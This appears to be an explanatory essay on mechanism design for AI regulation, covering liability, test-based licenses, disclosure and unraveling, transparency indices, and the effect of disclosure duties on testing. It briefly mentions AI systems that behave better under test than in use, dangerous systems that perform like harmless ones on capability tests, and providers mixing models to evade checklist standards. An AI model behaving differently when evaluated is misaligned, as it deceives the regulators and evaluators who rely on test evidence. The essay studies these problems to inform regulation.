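Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, solved a general version of this problem. Their regulator sets a monopolist's price and subsidy as functions of the cost it reports, and tries to maximize a weighted sum of consumers' benefits and the firm's profit. A firm with low costs can claim high ones, so the regulator has to leave it some profit. The regulator limits that profit by allowing less output from firms that report high costs. If the regulator valued profit as much as consumers' benefits, it would have no reason to cut output, because the profit would be a harmless transfer.

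A regulator that cannot pay subsidies has fewer options. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, removed the subsidy from Baron and Myerson's model and found conditions under which the best policy is a price cap, which the regulator can apply without asking the firm for any information. Under some conditions the best cap keeps every firm in the market, while under others it can be best to exclude the firms with the highest costs.

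### When the developer sincerely disagrees

The effect of liability depends on the developer's own estimate of its risk, which may be wrong. Suppose the developer of a high-risk system has enough money to cover the $10bn loss but sincerely puts the chance of that loss at 0.5% when it is actually 3%. Under full liability it expects to pay $50m, so it deploys. In this example, any developer that puts the chance below 1% will deploy.

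In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a single developer expects less harm from its AI system than the regulator does, and neither changes its view because the other disagrees. The developer can sell the system to some or all of a population in each of two periods. Each person's use harms the others, but nobody knows how much. Selling first to a limited group, which the paper calls beta testing, may show how large the harm is before a wider release. The chance that a test with *m* users is informative is (*m*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of users that guarantees an answer. Because *α* is between 0 and 1, the first users raise this chance the most.

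A tax equal to the harm actually done has the same effect as full liability. It leads to the best outcome if the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs. An optimistic developer, however, expects a smaller tax bill and releases systems that the regulator would hold back.

The regulator could instead tax expected harm using its own estimate. But an optimistic developer also overestimates how often a test will lead to a profitable release, so it wants to test on too many people. The tax has to correct for this by charging more optimistic developers more. If the regulator based the tax on developers' stated beliefs, developers would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less.

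The policy that reaches the optimum has two stages:

1. The regulator compares the expected benefits and harms of full release by its own estimate. If the benefits are larger, it allows full release. Otherwise it permits only a beta test and limits the number of users to what it considers best.
2. After both sides have seen any results, the regulator either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

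When the limit applies, every developer in the model would like to test on more people than it allows, so they pool, all testing on exactly the maximum number. The policy reaches the optimum without eliciting any private information about what they believe. The regulator also doesn't need to commit to the policy in advance, since at each stage it does what it thinks best at the time.

This is possible because Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs and treat the developer's optimism as an honest difference of opinion, so the regulator loses nothing by ignoring it. In the running example, however, the developer does know more, and a regulator that treats both types alike loses $45m on average. Guerreiro and colleagues do expect taxes on actual harm to perform well if developers are much better informed than regulators, disagree little with them and face effective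 liability.

The limit on users also works for every developer only because none is more pessimistic than the regulator. The policy further assumes that both sides can see test results and that a release can be reversed. When 30% of systems are high-risk, as in the running example, allowing all of them is worthwhile on average, so the regulator would permit full release immediately and withdraw the harmful ones later. At 60%, the average value is −$34m, so the regulator would require a test first. If a release cannot be reversed, the regulator makes a single decision based on its initial estimate.

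The comparison with taxes is also narrow, because the taxes that fall short under private beliefs charge a fixed amount per user. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues construct a tax that does as well as the two-stage policy by confiscating the developer's revenue unless it serves the efficient number of users. The two-stage policy's advantage therefore comes from controlling the number of users, which a regulator can do through a permit or a severe enough tax.

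Their analysis of limited assets supports the earlier concern about liability. When taxes cannot exceed the developer's revenue, taxes on actual harm fail even if everyone has the same beliefs. Taxes on expected harm lead to the right final decision but also to testing on too many people, while the two-stage policy still works.

The March 2025 version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), recommends the same policy but assumes that the developer suffers from the harm as much as any household does. The 2026 version also covers a developer that suffers none of it, as in the running example. It cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model announced in April 2026, as a case of a developer choosing limited testing on its own. This is evidence that developers sometimes see value in such tests, but developers in the paper's model also choose to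 test and still include too many users.

### Licenses that depend on test results

Tests sometimes pass bad products, so a developer that knows its system is bad may take the test anyway and hope to be lucky. Bates, Jordan and colleagues study this bluffing in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), with drug approval as their main example. Suppose a clinical trial costs $10m, approval is worth $1bn, and 5% of useless drugs pass by chance. A company that knows its drug is useless can still expect to make $50m on average, or $40m after paying for the trial. Ramdas and Wang conclude in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) that ordinary statistical testing is not incentive compatible, because it does not discourage such companies from applying.

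One remedy is to make the test stricter when approval is more valuable. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) traces this idea to Tetenov (2016), which tied the passing threshold to the experiment's cost and the benefit of approval. In the drug example, the regulator could approve at most 1% of useless drugs, because a 1% chance of earning $1bn is worth $10m, the cost of the trial.

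The same reasoning shows that a flat fee can separate the two types of AI developer once it is tied to a test. Developers would pay a non-refundable fee to take the test instead of posting a bond. Taking the test is worth 0.2 × 100 = $20m to a high-risk developer and 0.9 × 100 = $90m to a low-risk one, so any fee between those amounts keeps out only the high-risk developer. The bond is still cheaper for honest applicants, since a low-risk developer pays at least $20m under the fee but only about $2.5m on average under the smallest effective bond.

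Bates and colleagues go beyond a simple pass or fail. Their regulator offers a menu of contracts, each of which caps what the applicant can earn according to the strength of the evidence. The caps follow from *e-values*, which are scores that are never negative and average at most 1 for any product that fails the regulator's standard. If the applicant pays a cost *C* and may earn up to *C* times its score, its expected profit is

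*C* × (average score − 1).

The applicant's expected profit from a bad product cannot be positive, whichever option it chooses from the menu. With a $20m fee in the AI example, a pass worth $100m corresponds to a score of 5 and a failure to a score of 0. A high-risk system averages 0.2 × 5 = 1, so its developer expects no profit. A low-risk system averages 4.5, so its developer expects a profit of $20m × (4.5 − 1) = $70m. The same scores limit statistical errors, because a bad product has at most a 5% chance of scoring 20 or more. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the approach to experiments that change as results come in.

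### Which safety standards a license can enforce

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, apply this approach to AI and ask which standards it can enforce. In their model, a provider pays an entry fee and chooses a license from a menu. The license sets the maximum price the provider can charge based on test results, up to an overall cap. The regulator sees only the system's outputs, so a provider's type is its *evidence distribution*, the probability of each possible test result. The regulator wants every non-compliant provider to find entry unprofitable and every compliant provider to find at least one profitable license.

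They prove that a menu can achieve both aims if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. *Closed* means that distributions on the set's boundary are also non-compliant. *Convex* means that any mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant.

To see why convexity is necessary, suppose a provider has two non-compliant models and answers each request with one of them at random. Its expected earnings from any license are the average of what it would earn with each model alone. If neither model would earn back the entry fee, the mixture wouldn't either. So a menu that excludes both models also excludes the mixture, which is a mistake if the standard counts the mixture as compliant.

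The other half of the proof constructs a suitable menu. If the non-compliant set is closed and convex, then for each compliant provider, some way of scoring test results gives that provider a higher average score than any non-compliant provider. The regulator rescales this score into payments so that the highest-scoring non-compliant provider would, on average, just recover the fee. The compliant provider then earns more than the fee on average, and the regulator adds a license with these payments to the menu.

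A checklist of separate requirements usually violates the condition. One such checklist would let a system assist with at most 5% of dangerous biology requests and 5% of dangerous hacking requests.

| | Biology requests assisted | Hacking requests assisted | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 8% | No |
| Model B | 8% | 1% | No |
| Random mixture of A and B | 4.5% | 4.5% | Yes |

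A provider is non-compliant if it fails either the biology requirement or the hacking requirement, so the non-compliant set is the union of the sets that fail each one. Each of these sets may be convex, but their union usually is not. The regulator then has to either admit a non-compliant model or exclude a compliant mixture of non-compliant ones.

Singh and colleagues regard such mixing as a way to evade the rules without improving the models. They are right if the limits exist because no single model should be that helpful to hackers, and a regulator that could inspect the models separately would close this loophole. But if the limits are meant to hold down the average number of dangerous answers, the mixture meets them.

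They suggest two ways around the problem. The regulator can treat all mixtures of non-compliant models as non-compliant, which keeps bad providers out but also excludes some that meet the standard as written. Or it can replace the checklist with a single average, which always satisfies the condition. For safety, the weakness of an average is that a low rate on one risk can offset a high rate on another. A limit of 4% on the average of the two rates would exclude both models and their mixture, but it would admit a model that assisted with no biology requests and 7.9% of hacking requests.

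The first of their three experiments simulates mixing. The regulator prohibits three distributions over three possible results, each slightly uneven, such as 35%, 35% and 30%. A provider mixes them equally, which produces each result a third of the time. A regulator that compares the evidence with each prohibited distribution separately grants the license, because the mixture differs from all of them. If the regulator also tests against every possible mixture, the provider chooses not to participate.

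The second experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of bird images that models must classify as waterbirds or landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear against water, so a model can do well by relying on the background. The non-compliant provider used a model with standard training, which often relies on this shortcut. The compliant provider used one trained with a method that reduces this reliance. The entry fee was 15 and the license was capped at 250. After 300 samples to set the baseline, the compliant provider's license grew to the cap, while the other provider never recovered its fee. The difference came mainly from hard images, such as waterbirds on land. But the regulator defined non-compliance using mixtures of the standard model and random guessing, so it already had an example of a bad model, which a regulator looking for an unfamiliar danger would not have.

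In the third experiment, simulated providers had to keep the difference between two groups' rates of favorable predictions below 0.6. Each provider in effect bet on its own fairness. Its license was initially worth the same as the fee, and each pair of predictions, one from each group, multiplied that value by 1 + *λ*(0.6 − *d*), where *λ* is the size of the bet and *d* is 1 if the two predictions differed and 0 if they matched. Non-compliant providers could not expect to gain, but some compliant ones also stayed out, because participation began only when the true difference fell to about 0.45. Providers with a true difference of 0.5 did not enter because *d* overstates the difference between the groups. With the rates used in the simulation, a true difference of 0.5 produces an average *d* of 0.58, so the expected gain is small.

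The experiments support the theory for simple, frequent and measurable failures. Dangerous capabilities are harder to test for, and a system that behaves better in tests than in use would produce misleading evidence under any license. Singh and colleagues assume in their proof that each provider maximizes its own expected profit, but they acknowledge that real providers may be cautious or irrational, or may coordinate. They also warn that making providers prove compliance may raise the cost of entry and strengthen large incumbents. A small company with a safe system may be unable to afford the fee, just as it may be unable to post a $25m bond.

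## Evidence that can be withheld but not forged

A developer can withhold a test log, but it can't easily fake a better log if outsiders can rerun the test. Economists call this kind of information *hard evidence*. It may let the regulator tell low-risk developers from high-risk ones without a fee, a bond or a threat of liability.

### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose five developers sell similar systems to hospitals. The expected harm to a hospital is $10m from one system, and $20m, $30m, $40m and $50m from the others. Each developer holds a log that proves its figure, and showing the log costs nothing. Hospitals know all of this except which developer has which figure, and they reduce the price they will pay by the harm they expect.

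If every developer stayed silent, hospitals would deduct $30m from each price, the average of the five figures. But this would not last:

1. The $10m developer shows its log, which cuts its deduction from $30m to $10m.
2. Hospitals now know that a silent developer is one of the other four, whose average is $35m. The $20m developer shows its log to avoid that deduction.
3. The average of the remaining three is $40m. The $30m developer had nothing to gain from disclosure at the start, but it now saves $10m.
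4. The average of the last two is $45m, so the $40m developer discloses as well.
5. Hospitals deduct $50m from the last developer's price whether or not it shows its log.

This process is called *unraveling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in separate papers in 1981. Each developer discloses because it would otherwise be mistaken for a worse one, so nobody has to require disclosure or promise anything in advance.

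In the running example, unraveling would let the regulator approve developers that prove they are low-risk and refuse the rest, which is worth $98m on average, as much as knowing every type. But low-risk developers have less reason to start disclosing when the regulator can only approve or refuse. If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would approve them all, because that is worth $53m on average. Low-risk developers would then gain nothing by disclosing, so universal silence is also an equilibrium. The regulator can prevent this by announcing that it will refuse silent developers. Low-risk developers then disclose, and the regulator has good reason to refuse the others. Any small reward for good results, such as extra sales, has the same effect.

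The main conditions for unraveling are that everyone knows every developer holds evidence, disclosure is free, and readers are skeptical of silence. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on other industries and concludes that unraveling is often incomplete. Sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, and make products harder to compare. With nutrition labels, for example, producers of healthier foods tend to disclose voluntarily and others often do not. Compulsory labels then change what people buy. If shoppers had already treated a missing label as bad news, they would have learned little from compulsory labels.

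### Developers with nothing to show

A developer may be silent because it never ran the test. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this possibility can stop unraveling, because developers with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for developers with no results.

Suppose that half of the developers in the running example hold test results that prove their system's type, and that outsiders cannot tell which developers have them. Low-risk developers with results disclose them, since good results also help sales, while high-risk developers with results say nothing. Out of every 100 developers, 35 therefore prove that they are low-risk. The silent group contains 35 untested low-risk developers and all 30 high-risk developers, 15 of whom are hiding results. Approving the silent group yields 35 × 140 − 30 × 150 = $400m in total, so the regulator approves it.

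As more developers hold results, the silent group loses low-risk developers but keeps all the high-risk ones. If *h* is the share of developers with results, the regulator is indifferent about the silent group when

0.7 × (1 − *h*) × 140 = 0.3 × 150,

which gives an *h* of about 54%.

| Share of developers with results | High-risk share of the silent group | Regulator's decision on the silent group | Average value ($m) |
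|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | Approve | 53 |
| 50% | 46% | Approve | 53 |
| 60% | 52% | Refuse | 58.8 |
| 80% | 68% | Refuse | 78.4 |
| 100% | 100% | Refuse | 98 |

Below 54%, the evidence doesn't change which systems reach the public. Many developers prove that their systems are low-risk, but the regulator would have approved those systems anyway, and it approves the high-risk ones too. It correctly suspects that some developers who submit no evidence are hiding bad results, but it is right to approve their systems because refusing them all would block too many harmless ones.

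Above 54%, the regulator refuses every silent developer, including low-risk ones that have no results. Those developers then have a strong reason to test, but whether developers test also depends on what they must do with bad results. A high-risk developer has a strong reason to say that it never ran the test, and the regulator can't check that statement unless somebody else knows about the test.

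The same thing happens in the hospital example. Suppose there are many developers at each level of harm, and half of those at each level have no log. Hospitals then expect about $34m of harm from a developer that discloses nothing, so developers with logs showing $30m of harm still disclose them, but those with logs showing $40m or $50m don't.

### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia studied firms that lose something even when they disclose good news. Suppose showing the log costs each of the five original developers $12m because it exposes trade secrets to rivals. The $10m and $20m developers still disclose. Hospitals then expect $40m of harm from a silent developer, so the $30m developer would save $10m by disclosing. This is less than the $12m cost, so the $30m developer stays silent and unraveling stops.

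The cost of disclosure determines how many developers disclose. At $6m, only the $40m and $50m developers stay silent. Above $20m, nobody discloses. Hospitals can no longer assume that a silent developer has the worst result, because it may have a fairly good result and a valuable secret. A silent $30m developer loses because hospitals treat its system as if the expected harm were $40m.

A regulator that can refuse deployment can overcome much larger disclosure costs than hospitals can. If it refuses silent developers, a low-risk developer in the running example will give up secrets worth almost $100m to prove its risk is low. But the evidence may not be worth that much to society. If the lost secrets benefit nobody else, each disclosure reduces the value of a low-risk system by the cost of disclosure, *c*. The average value is then 0.7 × ($140m − *c*), which exceeds the $53m from approving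 everyone only if *c* is less than about $64m. Above that, society would do better if the regulator approved everyone and left the logs private. The limit is higher if rivals use the secrets productively, because their gain offsets part of the developer's loss.

Developers can avoid some of the harm from disclosure by showing the log to the regulator in confidence. Rivals learn nothing unless the log leaks, and the regulator can still act on it. Hospitals have to rely on the regulator's decision, and may not learn from it how an approved system compares with others on sale.

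### Readers who trust silence too much

Unraveling also stops if readers do not treat silence as bad news. Suppose half the hospitals are skeptical and work out which developers are likely to be silent, while the other half always assume the original average of $30m. If the $40m and $50m developers say nothing, the skeptical hospitals deduct $45m and the others deduct $30m. The average deduction is $37.5m, less than either developer would face by disclosing, so both prefer to stay silent. The $40m developer would prefer to disclose only if more than two-thirds of hospitals were skeptical.

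Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a second player or said nothing, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, while the informed player earned more for a high one. In theory, informed players should reveal every number above 1. In the experiment, they revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones, and guessers overestimated the hidden numbers on average. The informed players predicted the guesses fairly accurately, so withholding was a sensible response to the guessers' behavior. Guessers became more skeptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

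Hospitals and regulators rarely get such prompt feedback. A dangerous system may operate for years without a visible accident, so its buyers may never learn that they misread the developer's silence.

Even people who get feedback may learn little from it. Erlei and colleagues asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, on loan applications, and on whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, participants could use their own judgment or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%, while people working alone were expected to get about 55% right. After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was correct.

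The experimenters varied how many of the ten systems were bad and what participants could see. Some saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy rating, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. A final group also saw a data quality rating, which identified the good systems with certainty.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Chance if its accuracy rating is high | Gain in earnings from showing accuracy ratings (coins per ten decisions) |
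|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

A correct answer earned 30 coins, so the first two gains are worth about one extra correct answer in ten. The ratings helped because participants avoided low-rated systems, but the ratings did not significantly change how often participants delegated. When nine systems were bad, participants would have done better answering on their own than delegating even to a highly rated system, but many still delegated.

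Participants who saw no ratings also misjudged how many systems were bad, overestimating the number when there were three and underestimating it when there were six or nine. Their estimates did not improve significantly over the 30 decisions. This matters for unraveling because the correct response to silence depends on how many sellers have something to hide.

Even with full disclosure, participants often made decisions themselves instead of delegating them to a good system. The experimenters tested full disclosure only with nine bad systems and one good one, which participants could always identify. These participants earned far more than those who saw no ratings, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and so gave up about 20% of what they could have earned by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted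 AI. This reluctance to delegate reduces a developer's reward for proving that its system is safe.

The experiment tests only how people respond to information. The experimenters decided what participants saw, so no seller chose to stay silent. Professional buyers may also be more careful than paid online participants working on unfamiliar tasks.

### What AI companies disclose

The AI market only partly meets the conditions for unraveling. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. A company received a point for each item it adequately disclosed, such as its training data, safety evaluations or how people use the model. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

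The average had been 58 in 2024, but much of the fall may come from stricter and different criteria. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Participation gives clearer evidence of reluctance. In 2024, 14 companies submitted reports on themselves. In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies, and only 7 submitted reports. The researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public information. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined and received no score. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, still presented the 2025 results as current.

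Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of both their models' capabilities and their risks. They more often leave out what an outsider needs to check the results, such as the code and prompts used in a test. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a high score might partly reflect answers the model had already seen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of qualities such as fairness. Companies' own risk evaluations are harder to compare with one another than results on these benchmarks.

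Many published safety results are not hard evidence in the full sense. If outsiders cannot rerun a test, they have to trust the company's account of it, and a company with a worse system could publish a similar account.

Disclosure costs may explain part of the pattern. Companies earned 27% of the available points for the resources used to build a model, including data and computing power, compared with 46% for the model itself and 49% for its distribution and use. Disclosing details about training data, for instance, can attract copyright lawsuits, and Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5bn in 2025.

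The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. That would fit with business customers asking harder questions than consumers do, but three companies are too few to establish it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. Under full unraveling, a company in the middle would keep disclosing to separate itself from those just below it.

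The scores measure how much companies disclose, so they cannot show whether companies that disclose less have more dangerous systems. The scores also depend on effort, since companies gained 9.7 points on average after seeing their first scores and correcting or adding to the record.

### When exaggeration helps the regulator

Developers can also mislead by choosing which genuine evidence to show. Suppose each developer has run the same test many times under slightly different conditions and can show whichever log looks best. The best log from a medium-risk system looks like one from a low-risk system. The best log from a high-risk system looks like one from a medium-risk system, but no log from a high-risk system looks like one from a low-risk system.

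Suppose the running example also includes medium-risk systems, so that 50% of systems are low-risk, 20% medium-risk and 30% high-risk. A medium-risk system causes $100m of expected harm, so deploying it has a net social value of $50m. The regulator wants to approve low-risk and medium-risk systems and refuse high-risk ones. It can do so by approving a system only if its developer claims it is low-risk and shows a matching log.

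| True risk | Claims the developer can support | If the regulator approves only "low" | If the regulator approves "low" and "medium" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "Low" | Approved | Approved |
| Medium | "Medium" or "low" | Approved after claiming "low" | Approved |
| High | "High" or "medium" | Refused | Approved after claiming "medium" |

Approving only developers that claim "low" risk is worth 0.5 × 140 + 0.2 × 50 = $80m on average, as much as a fully informed regulator could achieve. But medium-risk developers get approval by exaggerating how safe their systems are.

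No rule based on truthful claims achieves this. Let *p*(L), *p*(M) and *p*(H) be the chances of approval after a claim of low, medium or high risk. A medium-risk developer tells the truth only if *p*(M) is at least *p*(L), and a high-risk developer only if *p*(H) is at least *p*(M). The rule must therefore give high-risk developers at least as good a chance of approval as anyone else. The best such rule approves everyone and is worth only $35m.

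The revelation principle therefore fails here, at least in its usual form. A medium-risk developer obtained approval by claiming "low", so the truthful version of the rule must approve anyone who claims "medium". That lets a high-risk developer, which could not claim "low" under the original rule, get approval by claiming "medium". Green and Laffont first identified this problem in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986) and worked out when the principle still holds.

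Green and Laffont's condition excludes such cases by requiring that if one type can pass as a second, and the second can pass as a third, the first can also pass as the third. Capability tests may satisfy this condition, because a capable system can perform like a weaker one but the weaker one can't necessarily do the reverse. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, builds this asymmetry into a model of AI agents. If the condition is met, the revelation principle holds, but this may not help the regulator much, because if a dangerous system can perform like a harmless one at every level, a good test result doesn't show that a system is harmless.

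The $80m leaves out some of the harm from tolerating exaggeration. A medium-risk developer that describes its system accurately is denied the approval that rivals get by exaggerating. Official records would show 70% of developers claiming to be low-risk when only 50% are, which could mislead a government preparing for accidents. The rule also depends on high-risk developers being unable to produce a log that looks low-risk. If they found a way, the regulator would approve every system and the value would fall to $35m.

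A regulator may be able to reduce this kind of selection by choosing which evidence to ask for. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who hears from two economists with opposing views on the minimum wage. One can find 32 historical cases that support her side and the other only 8, but the politician has no time to count them. If the politician ranks all the cases at random and favors whoever can present the highest-ranked one, the economist with 32 wins 80% of the time (32/40). Similarly, a regulator could pick test conditions at random and ask for the matching log. A developer with only a few favorable results would be less likely to have a favorable log for those conditions.

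### Counting the evidence as part of the outcome

Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, argues that the revelation principle fails in Green and Laffont's example only because they define the outcome too narrowly, as just the decision, such as approval or refusal. Strausz also includes the evidence the developer must show. The regulator first asks each developer for its type, which the developer can state freely, and the answer determines both the evidence it must produce and the decision.

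| Developer's answer | Log it must show | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | One that looks low-risk | Approve |
| "Medium" | One that looks low-risk | Approve |
| "High" | One that looks high-risk | Refuse |

A medium-risk developer can now tell the truth and still be approved. It must produce a log that looks low-risk, because that log proves that its system is not high-risk. A high-risk developer has no such log, so it gains nothing by answering "medium".

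Strausz treats a demand for unavailable evidence as imposing a loss on the developer larger than anything it could gain. His example is a person with $10 in his pocket, who can say that he has $20 but cannot take it out. All types of developer can then give the same answers, although some answers would bring some types a prohibitive loss. The usual proof of the revelation principle therefore works again, and the regulator can look for the best rule among those under which developers answer truthfully.

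The new rule is worth $80m, the same as the old one, but it also gives the regulator accurate information about medium-risk systems as long as the answers stay confidential. The regulator can easily commit to the rule because it wants to approve those systems even after learning that they are medium-risk.

Finding the best rule can still be difficult. Heckett and Conitzer report that computing it is generally easy when the revelation principle holds in its usual form and tends to be hard when it does not. Strausz's version reduces the problem to familiar incentive constraints, but the regulator also has to decide which evidence to demand after each answer. With three types and three kinds of log, there are 27 ways to do this, but with ten of each there are 10 billion.

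His version also assumes that the regulator can require particular evidence, which the law may not allow. Suppose one developer's system is prone to helping with biological weapons and another's with hacking. The regulator wants each developer to install a filter for its own system's weakness. Each would rather install the other filter, which would block fewer of its customers' requests. Each has logs that prove its system's weakness but is allowed to withhold them. If the regulator has to assign one of the two filters to a developer that submits no logs, the developer that prefers that filter will withhold its logs to get it.

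The problem disappears if the regulator can require a log from everyone. Strausz shows that a regulator without this power can achieve the same result if it can respond to silence or unhelpful evidence with an outcome bad enough to deter every type. Under an approval rule, that outcome can be refusal, but a transparency rule that leaves developers free to deploy would need something else, such as a large fine.

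## Disclosure duties and the decision to test

A duty to disclose covers only what a developer knows, so a developer with no test results can comply without disclosing anything. Developers can often choose not to run the tests.

### The price of a test result

Suppose the developer in the running example can learn its system's type only by running a test, which reveals it with certainty. Before testing, it shares the regulator's estimate of a 30% chance of high risk. Approving an untested system is worth $53m to society on average, so the regulator approves it and the developer earns $100m. If the law makes developers publish their results, a developer that tests has a 70% chance of earning $100m and a 30% chance of earning nothing, an average of $70m. The duty therefore adds $30m to the developer's cost of testing. The same test is worth $45m to society, because it raises the average value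 of the regulator's decision from $53m to $98m.

Without the disclosure duty, the developer could hide a bad result. As long as the regulator approved silent developers, the developer would earn $100m whatever the result and would lose only the price of the test.

The problem arises only because the regulator approves untested systems. If 60% of systems were high-risk, the regulator would refuse untested ones. A developer that didn't test would then earn nothing, while one that did would expect to earn $40m, even if it had to publish the results.

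### Why a duty makes silence safe

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found a paradox in a model where testing is free: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding bad news, so sellers test and disclose to avoid suspicion. When sellers must disclose whatever they know, and buyers trust them to obey, silence shows only that a seller has not tested.

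The same thing can happen in the running example if testing is cheap. Suppose a test costs $2m and a good result lets the developer take $5m of sales from rivals.

- Under voluntary disclosure, a developer gains 0.7 × 5 − 2 = $1.5m by testing even if the regulator approves silent developers, so every developer tests. The silent ones are then all high-risk, and the regulator refuses them. The average value is 98 − 2 = $96m.
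- Under a duty to disclose, a silent developer must be untested, so the regulator approves it and it earns $100m. A developer that tests expects only 0.7 × 105 − 2 = $71.5m. Nobody tests, and the average value is $53m.

The disclosure duty costs society $43m on average, even though every developer obeys it. Without the extra sales, voluntary disclosure would also have an equilibrium in which nobody tests.

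Weaker enforcement reduces the earnings a developer loses by testing. Suppose the regulator discovers a hidden bad result 20% of the time, stops the deployment and fines the developer $100m. A developer that hides a bad result then expects to earn 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = $60m. A developer that tests expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = $88m, which is $12m less than it would expect without testing. If the fine rises above $400m, developers stop hiding bad results, but testing again costs them $30m.

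Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, study this trade-off with drug trials in mind. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from seeking information. When inspectors look for hidden results and find none, the public becomes more confident in a firm that reports nothing, so firms have less reason to test. In most of the paper's examples, enforcement still improved welfare. In one, imperfect enforcement did better than full enforcement or none, because a single policy had to cover several markets and strict enforcement would have ended testing in one of them.

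### When buyers bear the harm

A developer under a disclosure duty can find a test worth running if it can adjust its product's price to the result. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms whose products may harm buyers. Each firm has its own cost of testing. Unless the law requires disclosure, buyers cannot tell a firm that has not tested from one that is hiding a bad result.

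Suppose a firm can give away 100 units of its product and sells one fewer for each dollar it charges. Production is free, and the harm per unit is equally likely to be $20 or $60. Buyers treat the expected harm as part of the price. An untested firm charges $30, sells 30 units and earns $900. If a test shows $20 of harm, the firm charges $40, sells 40 units and earns $1,600. If the test shows $60 of harm, it charges $20, sells 20 units and earns $400. The firm therefore earns $1,000 on average if it tests, $100 more than if it doesn't, even if it must publish the result.

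Testing is worth more under voluntary disclosure. If half the firms test, buyers expect about $47 of harm from a silent firm, which earns about $711. A firm that tests earns $1,600 after a good result and, by staying silent, $711 after a bad one, so testing raises its average earnings by about $444.

In an earlier version of the paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) prove that with demand of this kind, and assuming efficient purchases, a test is worth twice as much to society as to a firm under a disclosure duty. In this example, the test is worth $200 to society and $100 to the firm, so the duty discourages useful tests that cost between those amounts. But under voluntary disclosure, firms would spend up to $444 on a test, and buyers never see the bad results. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better.

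*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) is more favorable to disclosure duties on sellers. In its model, sellers keep the whole benefit of a test, so under a duty to disclose they test exactly when it is worthwhile. Suppose a house is worth either $100,000 or $40,000, with equal probability, and a survey would reveal the value but could not change it. Under a duty, the seller expects $70,000 with or without the survey and does not pay for one. If the seller could hide a bad report, the survey might be profitable even though it benefits nobody else. Shavell found that buyers, however, may need the freedom to keep silent, since a buyer who had to reveal a valuable discovery would have less reason to look for it.

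Shavell's result for sellers assumes that they know no more than buyers do before testing. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) drop this assumption in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*. In their example, a homeowner suspects water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor to check. If the buyer could repair the damage, society benefits most from surveys of the houses most likely to have water under them. But under a duty to disclose, the owners of those houses avoid surveys so that buyers will take them for ordinary untested sellers. Bar-Gill and Porat find that voluntary disclosure can then be better than a duty, although the duty still wins in their basic model.

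AI developers often have such suspicions because they watch a system throughout its development. In the running example, a developer that privately puts the chance of high risk at 60% expects only $40m from testing under a duty, so it gives up $60m by testing instead of $30m. The duty therefore discourages testing most when a test is most likely to find high risk. Shavell's other assumption also fails, because the test's $45m benefit is avoided harm to outsiders, and the developer keeps none of it.

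### A duty to test

Lawmakers could require developers to test as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control what firms find out, it should also make them disclose it. Real testing requirements fall well short of that control. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, or to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test fire resistance for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic.

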